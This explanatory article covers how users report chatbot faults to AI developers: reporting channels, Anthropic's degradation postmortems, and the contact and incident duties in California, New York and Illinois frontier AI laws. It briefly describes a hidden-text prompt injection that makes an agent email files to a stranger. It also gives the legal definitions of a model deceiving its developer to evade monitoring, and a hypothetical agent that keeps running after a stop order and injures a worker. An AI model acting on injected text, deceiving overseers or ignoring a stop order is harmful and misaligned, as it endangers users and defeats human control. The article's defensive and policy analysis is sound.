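# How users can report AI model behaviour to developers

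## What a user report is and where it can go

People who use AI chatbots sometimes get false, dangerous or offensive answers, and most of the companies behind popular chatbots offer some way to tell the company about them. A *report* is a person's message to a company about something its AI model did. A *reporting channel* is any route a company provides for such messages, together with the people and software that receive them. Channels range from a thumbs-down button under an answer to bounty programmes, which pay security researchers for the problems they find.

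In an invented case, a man who takes a blood thinner because he once had a clot in his leg tells a chatbot that he has been bruising easily. It answers that he should stop taking the tablets. Before stopping, he rings his pharmacist, who tells him to carry on because stopping suddenly could bring on another clot. He has come to no harm, but he would still like the chatbot's developer to know, because the next person may not ring anyone.

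Two companies may be involved in a chatbot. The *developer* trained the model, and the *operator* makes the chatbot available to the public. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both. If the man was using the chatbot on his pharmacy chain's website, the chain is the operator, and the developer is probably another firm whose name he has never seen. A *third party*, someone other than the operator and the user in the conversation, can also make a report, as the man's daughter could after he sends her a screenshot.

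### Routes into the company

If the developer runs the chatbot itself, the most immediate way to report a problem is the rating button. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to inspect 40 products with generative AI features, and found a feedback mechanism in 32 of them. When a consumer rates an answer from Claude, its developer, Anthropic, stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the consumer's user ID before using it. This protects the consumer's privacy, but presumably also means that nobody can write back to them about the problem they reported.

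Developers can also use ratings in training. Frik and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI traced an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o partly to a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, which drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. So a thumbs-down on the blood-thinner answer might slightly change a later model even if no employee reads the conversation.

Frik and colleagues watched 13 eBay customers try to report hypothetical problems. Several who had a serious harm to report ignored the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which they took for a way to vote, and searched the menus for a reporting option or customer support. Some wanted to tell the chatbot itself. In ChatGPT, the thumbs-down button does lead to a reporting option. OpenAI tells users to press it, tap "Select an issue" and choose "Safety or Legal concern".

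Anyone can also use OpenAI's public web form, *Report Content*, to describe a possible policy violation or illegal content. They can include any links they have and, if possible, name the law that the content breaks. The form is better suited to reporting a stranger's shared chat than private advice about tablets, though the man can use it. Automated systems and a trained team of experts review reports about ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

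Email is easier in his case. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* gives a user-safety address for outputs that people believe to be inaccurate, biased or harmful, and Anthropic lists it among the inboxes it monitors. His daughter could also write to it. According to Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, the report only needs enough detail for staff to replicate the issue.

Users can easily confuse the support desk with that address. A customer on Claude's free plan who asks for help reaches Fin, an AI support bot. Apart from Fin, Anthropic's *How to get support* offers free users little except help with account matters such as deletion. For individual subscribers on paid plans, Fin can pass the question to a human team. Perplexity, which runs a search chatbot, does send complaints about answers to its support desk. In *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, Gomez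 invites users to press a flag icon, open a support ticket or write to the support address, and includes misinformation among the problems to report.

Security programmes have different readers and a much narrower scope. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, whose submissions go to its safety and security bounty teams. The programme covers, for example, attacks in which someone's text hijacks a user's AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering), provided the attack works at least half the time. Other flaws may earn a reward case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and can be fixed in discrete steps. Advice to stop a blood thinner meets the first condition, but it is doubtful that it meets the second, since a model that is wrong about one drug may be wrong about many.

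### Routes around the company

A complaint to a regulator goes to officials who check whether a company broke a rule but can't retrain the model. Anthropic's support pages direct British users to a route for complaints about its duties under the Online Safety Act, and give Australians information about their eSafety Commissioner. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, takes incident reports from organisations, especially those in government and critical infrastructure, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI provides for a state-run reporting route.

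Editors, researchers and anyone else who is interested can read the reports in public incident databases. The AI Incident Database collects publicly reported harms, and the AI Vulnerability Database takes submissions about failures at any developer. An entry may help someone see, for example, that several companies' chatbots give the same bad advice about blood thinners. But it does little to get the problem fixed quickly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed twelve reporting systems and introduced an open-source reporting form, found that recipients do not pass reports on to other groups by default. For security researchers, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University partly fills this gap. Its staff help the person who found a weakness and the affected companies work together.

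The remaining option is social media, where posts are public but nobody has to act on them. Longpre and colleagues blame confusing reporting channels for the habit of posting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) there, sometimes irresponsibly. The man would be publishing his medical history on the chance that someone at the company notices. Still, it is understandable that people post publicly. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports interviews with 20 long-term users of AI companions, who described platforms that deflected responsibility for harm. The researchers recruited them from Reddit forums about AI companions, so people with a lot to say about the subject are probably over-represented.

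### Flaw, incident, hazard, vulnerability

Which of these readers should receive a report depends partly on the kind of problem it describes. Longpre and colleagues use four terms for such problems.

- A *flaw* is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It is the broadest term.
- An *incident* is an event in the world that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy.
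- A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.
- A *vulnerability* is the same thing in the language of computer security, where people usually mean a weakness that someone could exploit.

Two questions from their form largely determine how a report is classified: has the flaw already caused harm, and could someone with bad intent use it? For the man who rang his pharmacist, both answers are no, so his report describes a hazard. If another customer gets the same answer from the AI, stops the tablets and ends up in hospital with a clot, the same flaw has caused an incident. Suppose a researcher discovers that a hidden line of text on a web page makes an AI agent email the reader's files to a stranger, and she tries it only on her own account. She has found a vulnerability. If a thief has already used that line on real people, the report describes both an incident and a vulnerability,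 and the company has to help the people whose files were stolen and fix the flaw.

Whether the blood-thinner case counts as an incident depends on the test used. In its Usage Policy, Anthropic classes advice on stopping a medication as high-risk and requires a qualified person to review it before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. If the pharmacy chain built its chatbot on Claude and no pharmacist checked the answer, the chain breached that policy, which is enough for an incident under the definition above. But Longpre and colleagues ask on their form only about harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure, and the man would truthfully answer no. A company that wants to count its incidents therefore has to choose a test.

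*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, draws the lines differently. It uses "vulnerability" only for weaknesses whose exploitation damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and "hazard" for unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. It proposes separate but cooperating processes for the two because the work needs different skills. It also acknowledges that the categories can overlap, since an attacker's hidden text can make a model produce harmful advice.

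### When the developer and the operator are different companies

Sidhpurwala and colleagues also argue that flaws appear in the whole system, not just the model. A model may be able to make unsafe pictures, but an application that never uses it to make pictures does not have that vulnerability. Similarly, the pharmacy chain's chatbot may give bad advice because of the model, the chain's instructions, or an outdated leaflet it looked up, and different people can fix each of these.

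| What might change | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| The chain's instructions to the model, and the leaflets it looks up | Operator |
| Whether a pharmacist checks drug advice before the customer gets it | Operator |
| Which model the chatbot runs on, and whether it stays online | Operator |
| What the model learned in training | Developer |
| Filters that block certain questions or answers | Either |
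| The chain's access to the model | Developer, or the cloud company that resells it |

One in-between case is GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI lets members of the public configure. If a GPT is problematic, OpenAI can stop distributing it, and its builder can edit the configuration to remove the problem.

The man first has to find out whom to write to. Anthropic requires companies that use Claude in public-facing products to tell customers they are talking to an AI, but the companies don't have to name Anthropic, Claude or the model. So he will most likely write to the pharmacy chain. His report will stay there unless an employee realizes that the model is at fault and forwards it.

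Developers often cannot find the conversation without the user's help. Many operators rent models through a cloud company. Microsoft promises these customers that their prompts and the model's answers are not available to OpenAI or the other developers whose models it hosts and sells directly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that developers have no access to logs, prompts or answers on Bedrock, its service for renting models. For certain models, however, AWS now requires a setting under which it may keep customers' data and share it with the developer. Employers can also remove one way of reporting. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that an organisation's owner can switch off the rating button for all its members on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans.

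A report that goes to the developer first can stall in the same way. The developer's staff may have no record of the conversation, and they cannot rewrite the chain's instructions. They can warn the chain, or limit or suspend its access to the model, which is a severe response to one bad answer about tablets. Anthropic's *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API* describes safety as a responsibility the company shares with the firms that build on its models. In practice, somebody at one firm has to forward the report to the other.

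### What companies learn by other means

Developers have other ways to find out about bad behaviour, but a user's report can include facts that are missing from the conversation. OpenAI runs automated tools over prompts, answers and uploads to detect harmful content, and Anthropic has detection models that can trigger a block on a response. Such software works from the text of the conversation. Advice to stop taking a tablet can read like ordinary health information, and the chat may not mention the old clot or the pharmacist's warning that made it dangerous, but the man can include both in his report.

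Testing before release covers the situations the testers thought of. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw in advance, particularly when people use a system in settings they never considered. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that a hazard can also emerge years after release, as expectations of what is safe change.

An employee who complains internally knows what happened inside the company. For example, a tester might object to her manager that the firm decided to release a model despite its poor scores on drug questions. She may need protection from her employer. The man with the bruises knows nothing about the scores or the decision and can report only the one answer he received.

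### From receipt to answer

The work on a report falls into five stages.

1. **Receive.** The company gets the message and keeps it, ideally with the conversation attached.
2. **Sort.** Staff or software decide what kind of report it is, how urgent it is and who should handle it. The usual word is *triage*, borrowed from emergency medicine. Advice to stop a blood thinner should overtake a complaint about tone.
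3. **Investigate.** Someone tries to get the bad answer again. This takes time, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues note, because a model's outputs vary: it may give sound advice nine times and tell the tenth person to stop the tablets.
4. **Fix.** The developer changes the model or a filter, or the operator changes its instructions. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would have staff track the problem until they can close it, and where possible add a regression test, which they rerun on later versions to catch the flaw if it returns.
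5. **Answer.** Someone tells the man what the company did, or that it did nothing. On its public form, OpenAI says the person who reports should get an acknowledgement of receipt; if the company then acts on a policy violation, it promises to notify the owner of the content.

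## Why a developer might want reports from users

Each of those stages takes staff time, and a developer already tests its models before release and uses software to check conversations afterwards. The best reason to ask users as well is that some faults are too rare for a test to catch but still common enough to reach many people in a product with millions of users.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

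In a made-up example, a model gives a certain kind of dangerous answer in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. Before release, the developer tests it on 10,000 conversations that resemble what the public will ask. Each conversation has a 0.99999 chance of not producing the dangerous answer, so the chance that the test misses it entirely is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need about 300,000 conversations, and someone would still have to recognise the answer as dangerous.

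If the public has 100 million conversations a day with a released model, a fault occurs in 1,000 of them, and 1% of the people affected report it, the developer receives ten reports on the first day. Staff reading 10,000 random conversations a day would need about a month to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, by which time it would have occurred about 30,000 times.

This comparison is a little unfair to testers, who don't pick conversations at random. If the fault turns up in one in ten conversations where someone on a blood thinner mentions bruises, testers who think of that case have a more than 99% chance of finding the fault in 50 such conversations. But they have to think of the case first, and a report can give them the idea. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that reports from individuals are good at revealing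 such "unknown unknowns".

Anthropic's Clio software also groups similar chat transcripts and labels the groups, partly to find uses that nobody expected. But Dai and colleagues point out that a collection of all chats differs from a collection of the chats that people thought had gone wrong.

### What users know about their own case

People who use AI at work often know things that the conversation leaves out. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, a product that writes up doctors' appointments. Such comments might reveal a pattern of mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. A wrong dosing time can look normal to anyone who reads the note later, but the doctor can catch it because she remembers what she told the patient.

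The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives much the same reason for collecting feedback. *Measure*, part of its guidance on managing AI risk, warns that the people who develop and deploy a system may be unable to see or recognise many of its effects.

Users know much less about other people's cases than about their own. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harmful, especially when they did not know how it had treated other people. They also describe how doctors noticed heart inflammation in individual patients after COVID-19 vaccination, but only a later analysis of many reports to the US vaccine reporting system established that the raised risk was limited to younger men. A developer likewise has to combine reports before it can learn much about how a fault is distributed among users.

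### Anthropic's accounts of degraded answers

Regular users of a product may also notice when it gets worse. The most detailed public evidence comes from two episodes at Anthropic.

In early August 2025, users began telling Anthropic that Claude's answers had got worse. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, staff found these complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation, which found three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models.

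The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

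On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured another group of servers. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some who asked for code got obvious syntax errors. The company undid the change on 2 September.

The third fault came from new code for choosing each word of an answer, which Anthropic deployed on 25 or 26 August (its account gives both dates). The code exposed an old bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong ones, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers first saw the bug in the Haiku 3.5 model and removed the new code there on 4 September. Users' complaints about another model, Opus 3, then helped show them where else to look. The engineers noticed that these complaints fitted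 the same bug, and removed the new code from Opus 3 on 12 September.

Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations, checking answers by hand and trying changes on small groups first. It says it missed the faults partly because its evaluations were noisy and partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

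Privacy rules made the investigation harder. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can look at conversations, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback. The engineers therefore could not examine some of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

Afterwards the company developed evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public. It added a test for unexpected characters and promised tools for investigating users' feedback without sacrificing their privacy. It also asked users to keep sending reports, through a command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button.

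A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes.

| What Anthropic changed | Date | Effect | Date fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default amount of reasoning, from high to medium | 4 March | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
| How it cleared old reasoning from idle sessions; a bug made this happen at every turn | 26 March | Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tools | 10 April |
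| Its standing instructions, to make answers shorter | 16 April | The quality of code fell | 20 April |

Anthropic's staff again could not easily tell the first reports from ordinary complaints, and neither their own use of the product nor their evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the forgetfulness bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing before Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version and to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It credits people who used the feedback command, or who posted "specific, reproducible examples online", with making the fixes possible.

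These accounts come from the company itself, which could easily thank customers even if their reports had helped little. Its story is more believable because Anthropic also admits that complaints had been coming in for weeks in August 2025 before it opened an investigation. The early reports were correct, but they did little good until there were a lot of them.

Users can also be wrong about a decline. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, which covers part of the 2025 episode, the programmer Simon Willison remarks that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. In this case the complaints were right, and the fault he was writing about lasted 56.5 hours. It's doubtful that either episode shows users noticing a slow drift, because each of the six problems began with a particular change, even if the overlap made the decline look gradual.

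A developer also can't always tell from reports what to do. Anthropic reduced Claude's default amount of reasoning in March 2026 after users complained that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Users then complained about the reduction, and Anthropic reversed it.

### An alternative to posting in public

Users who can't report a fault privately may post about it instead. This can work. In 2025, complaints on X about the flattering version of GPT-4o helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw it. Dai and colleagues observe that this fault was unusually suited to social media because it seemed to affect everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A post about a fault that affects only a few people, such as patients on one drug, may never become popular. A private channel can take reports that are too dull to spread on social media or that contain someone's medical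 history. It also gives the developer a chance to fix the weakness behind a jailbreak before other people copy it.

People may still complain in public when they have a private way to report problems. Claude Code had a feedback command in spring 2026, but users still complained on X. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. A senior AI executive at AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. These people wanted Anthropic to acknowledge a problem, so a feedback form would have met that need only if someone replied.

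Public posts also let users see that others have the same problem. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts served as a rough count of how many people the GPT-4o fault affected. They also warn that a company that runs its own reporting channel can ignore what it learns. A private channel is therefore most attractive to people whose reports are sensitive or dangerous to publish, and less useful to those who mainly want to pressure the company.

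### What standards and voluntary commitments ask for

A developer may also want a reporting channel because it has promised to follow a standard that recommends one. The three most important documents here differ in how much they recommend.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Under its provision Measure 3.3, organisations should set up processes that let users, and the communities a system affects, tell them about problems and appeal against its results. These processes should be "integrated into AI system evaluation metrics", so that what people report affects how the organisation judges its system. NIST's suggested actions include measuring how many people take part and how many know that they can.

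Another provision, Manage 4.1, covers monitoring after release and calls for "mechanisms for capturing and evaluating input from users and other relevant AI actors", as quoted in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording of both provisions may change.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. NIST, in a comparison with the standard's final draft, lists the relevant items as "External reporting" and "Communication of incidents". *Understanding ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.8*, a guide from ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, interprets the first as requiring organisations to give users and other interested parties accessible ways to report a system's adverse impacts. The standard, which IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*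 describes as light on detail, largely leaves the form of the channel to the organisation.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it commit to monitoring their models after release. Measure 3.5 lists examples of how to do this, including "collecting end-user feedback", "providing (anonymous) reporting channels" and "providing (serious) incident reporting forms". Signatories must consider these examples but don't have to adopt each one. Under Measure 9.1, they also commit to making it easier for users and others to report serious incidents by "informing such third parties of direct reporting channels, if available". The 
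words "if available" mean that this measure doesn't require a company to have such a channel. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that signing is voluntary and that a provider can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

*User Feedback* (2026), part of the State of Oregon's AI policy, describes feedback as "a good early-warning radar". Under the policy, custom-built or configured AI systems should let employees and the public give feedback, and a human should review that feedback.

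None of the three main documents on its own makes a strong case for a reporting channel, since a company could satisfy much of their wording with a form that few people find. But an employee who wants a better channel can cite them when asking for funding.

### The case against a channel

Cost is the most obvious objection. Suppose the product in the earlier example gets 10,000 reports of all kinds each day, another invented figure. If a person spent two minutes on each, the company would need about 42 people working eight-hour days just to read them. Software can reduce that number by doing some of the first sorting. Missing a fault also costs money. Anthropic had already lost some customers by the time it reset every subscriber's usage limits in April 2026.

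If a developer receives 10,000 reports a day, chance alone would typically move the total by about 100 (the square root of 10,000). Ten extra reports about a dangerous answer on blood thinners would not show up in that total. But if staff counted reports by subject, a developer that normally gets two a day about blood thinners would notice twelve. Developers therefore have good reason to pay someone to sort reports rather than rely on the total.

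Reports raise a privacy objection because they bring sensitive conversations to a company's staff, sometimes including details about people who never agreed to share them. A user who presses thumbs-down may not realise that this sends the whole conversation. But without reports, engineers may look through conversations that nobody chose to send. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers had more freedom to examine conversations that users had reported than other conversations. A reporting channel can therefore let a company keep strict rules about unreported conversations, provided that it tells users what they are sending.

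Users who report faults are probably not typical, so a developer can't work out how common a fault is from the number of reports alone. It can still investigate the fault, since one good example may be enough to reproduce it.

Lawyers may also worry that a user's report gives the company knowledge that can create duties. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, a signatory must send the authorities an initial report within ten days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. If another customer stopped her blood thinner on a chatbot's advice and died, an email from her family could start the ten-day period.

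Closing the channel for user reports would not help a signatory much, because under the same code it has committed to reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents. A company that has not signed may still learn of an incident from an affected family's lawyer or a journalist, but later, when it has less time to protect other users. Opening a channel and leaving the reports unread is arguably the riskiest choice, because the company would then have dated warnings it had not acted on.

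## The contact requirement in three states' frontier AI laws

NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the European code are voluntary for US companies. Since January 2026, however, California law has given the developers of the largest models a small duty to let people contact them. New York and Illinois have copied this duty, and their versions take effect in January 2027.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer to publish a *transparency report* on its website when it releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must contain "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. The same words appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote New York's RAISE Act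 before it took effect, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

The other items on the list are the developer's website, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it.

### Who must comply and who risks a penalty

A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Few companies that offer a chatbot have done this. The pharmacy chain in the blood-thinner example would have no duty to its customers under these laws, even though they would probably write to it first. The developer whose model the chain rents might have to provide a contact route, but customers could use it only if they knew which developer it was.

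The duty begins when a developer *deploys* a model, which under all three acts means letting a third party use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. A third party seems to be anyone other than the developer, including an ordinary user, because otherwise a company could release a model to millions of people in its own app without publishing anything, which the legislators can hardly have intended. A model released before the law took effect needs no report until the developer substantially modifies it.

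| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give a contact route | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer, except colleges doing research | Every frontier developer |
| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| State agency | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
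| Who can sue for a penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can incur it | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |

The texts are similar by design. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the act with California's. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB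 315)*. Illinois gives large developers until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire auditors, but it does not give them extra time to provide the contact route. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers release their models nationwide. One report per model should usually satisfy all three states.

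A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, but its contact clause also covers smaller ones, although CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, reported that the act only targets companies above that size. A young company with rich investors and few paying customers could train a model above the threshold, leave the contact route out of its report and face no penalty under any of the three acts. All three acts preserve remedies under other laws, so another statute might still apply, but the New York and Illinois acts explicitly give private citizens no right to sue.

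Large developers do not risk much either. They face a penalty if they fail to publish a "compliant document", and a report with no contact route is presumably not compliant. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, so a missing email address is unlikely to cost a developer $1 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million.

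### What the clause leaves out

None of the acts defines "mechanism" or "communicate". The clause doesn't limit what people can write about, and it doesn't mention bad answers or safety. The developer has no stated duty to acknowledge or record messages, reply by a deadline or assign staff to the inbox. The clause also doesn't explicitly require the mechanism to keep working after the developer publishes the report.

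The same acts set much more detailed rules for other reporting channels. In California and Illinois, a large frontier developer must give the employees who manage its most serious risks a way to report dangers anonymously. It must send anyone who makes a report monthly updates on its investigation and any response. It must also share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director whom the report accuses.

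State officials also get better access to developers than the public does. In New York and Illinois, every large frontier developer must file the names and contact details of a main contact and two substitutes who are responsible for receiving officials' questions about the act. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed but leaves out the contact details, so users may have only a web form.

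### A narrow and a broad reading

On a narrow reading, the developer only has to publish a way for people to send it messages. A broader reading also requires that anyone can use that route and that the messages reach somebody who can deal with them.

The narrow reading is supported by the fact that legislators required replies and deadlines in the employee channel but not for the public. The clause also sits between the developer's web address and the model's release date, which would be an odd place for a complaints procedure.

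There are also good arguments for the broad reading. The web address is a separate item on the list, so the mechanism must be something more than that, and a link to the homepage should not be enough. People don't usually say they communicated with a company if it never looked at what they sent. The California Legislature directed that SB 53 "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". It also found that incident reporting helps monitor a model's effects after release, although that finding probably refers to reports to the state.

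Neither reading rules out a general support address. The clause does not require a dedicated safety team, so a message about blood thinners can lawfully go to the same inbox as billing questions. Whether anyone there recognises it as urgent depends on how the company sorts its messages.

A form that only account holders can open is more doubtful, because the legislators wrote "a natural person" rather than "a user" or "a customer". The man who used the pharmacy's chatbot has no account with the developer, and his daughter may never have used a chatbot. A company could argue that its account holders are natural persons and that anybody can sign up. However, making people accept its terms of service before they can complain is an unnecessary risk, because a public email address costs almost nothing.

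A developer might instead have a chatbot answer the messages. The clause requires a human at only one end of the exchange, and a company can communicate through software, as it does when it sends an automatic receipt. A chatbot that answers simple questions and passes the rest to staff would probably satisfy either reading. If the chatbot always closes the case itself and nobody sees what people wrote, the developer has a much weaker claim to have heard from them.

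An inbox that nobody reads is the hardest case. An address that returns every message to the sender fails the requirement under any interpretation, because it doesn't enable communication. An address that accepts the mail does let people send messages, so a court that took the narrow view might allow it, though that would be surprising if the company had never intended to open the mail. The more likely problem is that no one outside the company would find out. Users can't tell whether staff ignored a message or never read it, and the clause doesn't require the company to keep records that would show which.

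A company that abandons its inbox six months after a release is probably even safer from a penalty, because the penalty is for failing to publish a compliant document, and the document was compliant when the company published it. The next release would require a new report, and the company would find it harder to defend listing a contact route it knew was no longer monitored.

A court is therefore more likely to enforce the narrow reading, except perhaps against companies that exclude the public or clearly never intended to read the messages they receive. Anyone who runs a channel would still do well to plan for the broad reading. The extra work is mostly opening the channel to everyone and having someone read the reports, which the company needs to do anyway for the reports to be useful.

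Two other groups may have to interpret the clause before a judge does. The new office in New York can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and can consider further publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might ask developers to publish how many messages they receive, but it is less clear that it could order developers to answer them. In Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they comply with the section of the act that contains the contact clause. To check the clause properly, the auditor will have to send a test message or ask to see the inbox. The auditor must describe any material deviation, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

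### Meeting the clause in a system card

A developer can include the required information in a *system card* or model card instead of writing a separate transparency report. These documents describe a new model, its abilities and the tests it has undergone, and system cards can run to more than a hundred pages. The developer must publish the report "clearly and conspicuously", but the acts do not specify where in it the contact route should appear. An address near the end of a long card might therefore comply even if few users would find it.

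Anthropic and OpenAI could list reporting routes they already have. Anthropic's user-safety address would probably satisfy both readings. OpenAI's *Report Content* form is also open to everyone, but a strict reader could object that it has no place for concerns that are neither policy violations nor illegal content. A thumbs-down button would be a poor choice for any developer, because it works only for people using the product.

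The clause concerns what the transparency report contains, so a developer that has such a route still breaks the rule if it leaves the address out of the card and any other document that serves as its transparency report. Printing a general enquiries address is probably enough to comply, even if the developer has no user-safety team.

Anyone can check a particular card in a few minutes by searching it for an email address, form or contact page and following the link without logging in. They can then send a short question that needs an answer, such as which team handles reports of dangerous medical advice. If no reply comes, the developer may still have met its legal duty, but the card is of little use to a worried customer.

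### Reporting a critical safety incident to the state

The same acts also require each state to provide a way for developers and members of the public to report a *critical safety incident* to the state government. California's is already open. The California Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where anyone can file a report confidentially. The person filing gives the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

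Very few complaints from users will qualify. The acts recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

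The definition of *catastrophic risk* is also narrow. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

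If a customer stops taking her blood thinner on a chatbot's advice and dies, her death does not meet the definition, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and the model did not deceive its developer. Sixty such deaths would probably not meet it either, because bad medical advice is not on the list of catastrophic conduct, and 60 separate conversations may not count as a single incident.

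A theft in which hidden text makes AI agents send the thief strangers' files comes closer to being a critical safety incident, because the agents may be taking part in a cyberattack. But it would count only if it caused more than $1 billion of damage or seriously hurt more than 50 people. A user who persuades a model to give expert instructions for a nerve agent has found something very dangerous, but if nobody has used the instructions, no harm has resulted and there is no critical safety incident to report, so the user should write to the developer.

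One injury can be enough if someone loses control of a model. Suppose a warehouse uses an AI agent to run its machinery, the agent keeps running after being ordered to stop, and a robotic arm breaks a worker's wrist. The worker could reasonably report this to the state, but the acts do not define "loss of control", and an official might consider it an ordinary software fault.

Officials must review incident reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public, so even a report that qualifies may go unread. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, so outsiders will mostly have to rely on the states' anonymised summaries, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Critics quoted by CalMatters object that SB 53 leaves disinformation and discrimination out of its definition of catastrophic risk. Users can report either one to a company only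 through the company's own channel, or under a more specific law, such as California's SB 1119 on companion chatbots, if one applies.

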